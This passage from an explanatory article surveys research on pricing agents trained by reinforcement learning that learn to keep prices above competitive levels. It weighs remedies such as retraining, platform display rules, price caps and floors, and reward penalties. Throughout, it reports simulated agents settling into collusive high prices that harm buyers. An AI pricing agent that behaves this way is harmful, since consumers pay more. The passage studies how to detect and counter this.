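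Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also argue that high prices can result from incomplete exploration rather than sophisticated strategy. Their agents operated batteries that bought and sold electricity, and observed only past market prices and their own payoffs. The agents quickly learned to behave as if they were colluding.

This explanation can't cover every experiment, because the patient agents in the 2023 reply by Calvano and colleagues explored at random and still kept prices high. By exploring, an agent can correct an untested estimate, but it can also learn that its rival retaliates.

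For deep agents, continued exploration could even help keep prices high. Frick's agents tended to lose their punishing behaviour once the replay buffer held only identical experiences. If the agents keep trying different prices, the buffer stays varied and the punishments may survive. But an agent that keeps exploring may also discover a profitable way to undercut its rival.

How much profit a seller loses by exploring depends on current prices. If its rival charges the competitive price, choosing random prices between 1.43 and 1.97 costs the seller about a fifth of its profit. If the rival stays at 1.78, the same random prices earn 0.322 on average, about the same as charging 1.78. So exploration costs a seller least when prices are already high, as long as the rival doesn't react.

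A regulator can intervene in the market while the agents learn, instead of changing the agents themselves. Abada and Lambin report that a suitable intervention during learning, or a requirement that agents learn separately, can lead to socially desirable outcomes. A regulator that takes part in the market through its own learning agent can also do harm if that agent learns the wrong policy. *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (Brero, Lepore and colleagues, 2022) reports that in an earlier version of Abada and Lambin's study, from 2020, the regulator's agent left society worse off than collusion did.

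### Freezing and retraining

Freezing an agent makes its behaviour predictable, because the seller keeps using the policy it tested or showed to a regulator. But freezing doesn't lower a high price, and a rival that keeps learning can exploit the frozen agent, as Deng and colleagues' deep agents did with a tabular one.

Retraining an agent from scratch can disrupt high prices, because its rival has adapted to the old policy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue from their rematching test that retraining, rotating agents or letting new sellers enter would destroy coordination among frozen policies. They add that agents that keep learning can rebuild it.

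Agents would therefore have to be retrained before they learn to raise prices. At one price every 15 minutes, a year has about 35,000 periods. Rematched tabular agents needed roughly 40,000 periods to restore high prices, so yearly retraining might be just often enough. Hettich's deep agents began to raise their prices after 20,000 periods, or about seven months, so with yearly retraining their prices would rise for five months before each reset.

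How a seller retrains its agent also matters. If the seller uses its own sales records and has charged 1.78 all year, the new agent starts with no evidence about other prices. If one vendor retrains both sellers' agents together, the new agents are training partners, whereas coordination failed in the rematching tests because the agents had trained separately.

After each reset, the seller faces another period of poorly chosen prices. Starting from a pretrained policy shortens that period, but may also help high prices return sooner. The Australian Energy Market Commission, which writes the rules of the country's electricity market, considered the problem for algorithms that trade electricity from batteries. The trade news site RenewEconomy reports that the commission regards retraining these algorithms as impractical. The commission expects home batteries to help somewhat, because they can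 add supply when prices spike and so reduce the profit from high prices.

### What a platform can do

An online platform decides which products its customers see, so it can make low prices more profitable without access to any seller's agent. On Amazon, one seller appears in the "buy box" for each product and may get 80% or more of the sales. *Platform Design when Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020) studied rules that use this power.

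Their simpler rule shows buyers only the cheapest sellers. Sellers that compete to appear cut their prices to cost, but buyers lose some choice. In the standard test market, the figures for a platform that shows only one of the two sellers are:

| How sellers behave | Which sellers buyers see | Price | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | Both | 1.473 | 0.715 |
| Compete | Cheapest only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
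| Collude fully | Both | 1.925 | 0.327 |
| Collude fully | Cheapest only, chosen at random if prices are equal | 1.80 | 0.291 |

Buyers gain more from the lower price than they lose in choice if the sellers compete, but if the sellers collude fully, the price falls only to 1.80 and buyers are worse off. Johnson and colleagues prove that this holds generally in their model. The rule does make collusion harder to sustain, because a seller that undercuts its rival takes all the buyers. With two sellers and one place, full collusion requires a discount factor of at least 0.5, compared with about 0.39 when buyers see both sellers. Most simulated pricing agents have discount factors far above 0.5.

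Johnson and colleagues then added memory to the rule. A seller that cuts its price keeps its place in later periods, as long as it doesn't raise its price again and no rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. Suppose the margin is 0.10, both sellers charge 1.78, and one cuts to 1.62. If the rival retaliates by charging 1.54, it is only 0.08 cheaper, so buyers still see the seller that cut first. The rival would have to charge less than 1.52 to take its place. This makes retaliation more expensive and price cuts more attractive.

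With tabular Q-learning sellers, the simple rule lowered prices, but not always enough to make up for the lost choice. In some settings, consumer surplus rose by more than 35%. Under the rule with memory, it rose by more than 75% in some settings, even when sellers valued the future highly. In the published version, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) explain that such rules make it harder for the agents to take turns serving buyers and share the profit. However, the platform doesn't treat sellers equally, since a new seller that is 0.08 cheaper would stay hidden even if its lower price has nothing to do with retaliation.

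Brero and colleagues let the platform learn its own rule. A deep actor-critic agent sets a price ceiling, and buyers see every seller whose price is at or below it. Two tabular sellers with five possible prices learn for 50,000 periods under this rule. The platform freezes the sellers and receives the consumer surplus of the next 30 periods as its reward. It then changes the rule, and the sellers start learning again.

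The platform learned to bring consumer surplus close to its maximum in this market. Both sellers charged the lowest listed price above cost, about 1.24, and buyers still had a choice because they could see both sellers. The learned rules did better than both of Johnson and colleagues' rules. Waiting for the sellers to adapt was important. When the platform learned alongside them and received a reward every period, it did no better than Johnson and colleagues' rule with memory.

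The platform did not need access to the sellers' tables, but its training took 50 million periods. That is 18 hours on a computer, or about 1,400 years in a market with a new price every 15 minutes. A real platform would therefore have to train in a simulator first, and what it learned might not carry over if real sellers learn differently from the simulated ones.

A platform's own income can complicate its choice of rules. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, simulated sellers whose tabular learning agents set both a price and a bid for an advertising place. When buyers found it hard to search, the agents learned to bid less, which lowered the sellers' costs and brought prices below the competitive level. Buyers and sellers gained, and the platform could gain too, because higher sales brought in more commission.

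If the platform tried to recover its lost advertising income by raising the minimum bid, the agents moved even further towards low bids. Raising the commission worked better. Zhao and Berman also found lower prices on Amazon in product categories with both high estimated search costs and more signs of algorithmic pricing. That pattern fits the simulation but doesn't prove that learning agents caused the lower prices.

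### Price limits

Brero and colleagues also show how a price limit can fail. A fixed ceiling of 1.24 works well when each unit costs 1, but if the cost rises to 1.38, no seller can make a profit under the ceiling. In their test, consumer surplus fell to zero under a fixed ceiling that the platform had learned at the old cost. A rule that adjusted the ceiling to sellers' current prices worked much better, especially after training in which sellers sometimes charged random prices.

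A seller can protect itself by setting a ceiling on its agent's prices. Murthy and Pandey's agents could charge more than twice the monopoly price. A ceiling at the monopoly price would have limited the damage in the two runs that diverged, but the agents could still have charged the monopoly price.

Price floors are riskier for the public. A seller may add one to prevent its agent from selling at a loss or starting a price war. If both sellers in the standard test market set a floor of 1.60, neither agent can go below that price. Each seller then earns 0.27 instead of the competitive 0.223, even if neither agent has learned to punish price cuts. Sellers that agreed on such a floor would be fixing prices.

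Limits based on past prices, like those on Alibaba's agents, protect against sudden mistakes. But if prices were high throughout the period used to set the limits, the lower limit may keep them high.

### Penalties for high prices

Instead of forbidding high prices, a seller can make them less rewarding to the agent:

reward = profit − k × (price − benchmark), whenever the price is above the benchmark

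The weight k sets the strength of the penalty. In the standard test market, with the competitive price of 1.473 as the benchmark, k = 0.45 is enough to give both agents a lower reward whenever they charge the same higher price. At 1.925, each earns a profit of 0.337 but loses 0.203 to the penalty, leaving a reward of 0.134. At 1.473, there is no penalty, and each keeps its profit of 0.223. These numbers follow from the market's formulas and don't show whether deep agents would learn to charge 1.473.

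The calculation also assumes that the seller knows the competitive price. Suppose both sellers' unit cost rises to 1.20. The competitive price is now about 1.65, but a penalty based on the old benchmark keeps both agents at 1.473. Each earns 0.129 instead of 0.200. Buyers benefit at first, but a seller that can't cover its other costs may leave the market.

To update the benchmark, a seller needs to know the demand curve and both its own and its rival's costs. It can't just ask the rival, because exchanging such information may break competition law. If the seller uses average past prices instead, two sellers that have charged 1.78 for a year get a benchmark of 1.78, and the penalty has no effect on the price it was meant to lower.

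One way around this is to penalise regret, the measure used in Hartline and colleagues' audits. An agent charging 1.78 would be penalised because it could earn 0.032 more by charging 1.62 if the rival's price stayed the same. To calculate regret, the seller needs to know its own costs and demand, but not the competitive price. A patient agent might still keep its price high despite the penalty if it has learned that a price cut would start a price war.

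Penalties for price changes are meant instead to keep prices steady. Suppose a penalty subtracts 0.2 times the size of each price change from an agent's reward. Cutting the price from 1.78 to 1.62 then subtracts 0.032, which equals the extra profit from the first period. A patient agent may still make the cut if it expects the gain to last. But if the rival is likely to react at once, the penalty discourages the cut. The penalty therefore steadies the seller's prices, but it may also lead the public to pay more.

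### Why a remedy may not work on another method

The same penalty may change one agent's prices more than another's. Suppose an agent can charge only 1.473 or 1.78, and a penalty lowers the estimated value of charging 1.78 to 0.10 below that of charging 1.473. A deep Q-network then charges 1.78 only when it explores. An idealized soft actor-critic agent with a temperature of 0.1 still charges it 27% of the time.

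Remedies that target retaliation have a similar limit. Johnson and colleagues' rule with memory makes it harder to retaliate against a price cut. Frick's PPO agents kept prices high without retaliating, so removing their ability to retaliate would not by itself change their prices. The rule could still lower prices by rewarding the first seller to cut, but only if an agent tries a cut.

The results of Friedrich and colleagues suggest that shrinking the replay buffer, which stores past training data, could be a remedy for deep Q-networks. That remedy isn't available for PPO, which has no long-lived buffer. Mixing learning methods in one market isn't a dependable alternative, since it raised average profits in one of Deng and colleagues' tests.

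Sellers can also switch pricing methods after a platform imposes a rule. In simulations by Luo and colleagues, the policies and learning rates that sellers preferred depended on their costs, how long they expected to compete and the other options available. A platform rule would change those choices too. Even if a researcher tests the rule on two tabular agents and finds low prices, a seller may earn more under the same rule by switching to a deep agent.
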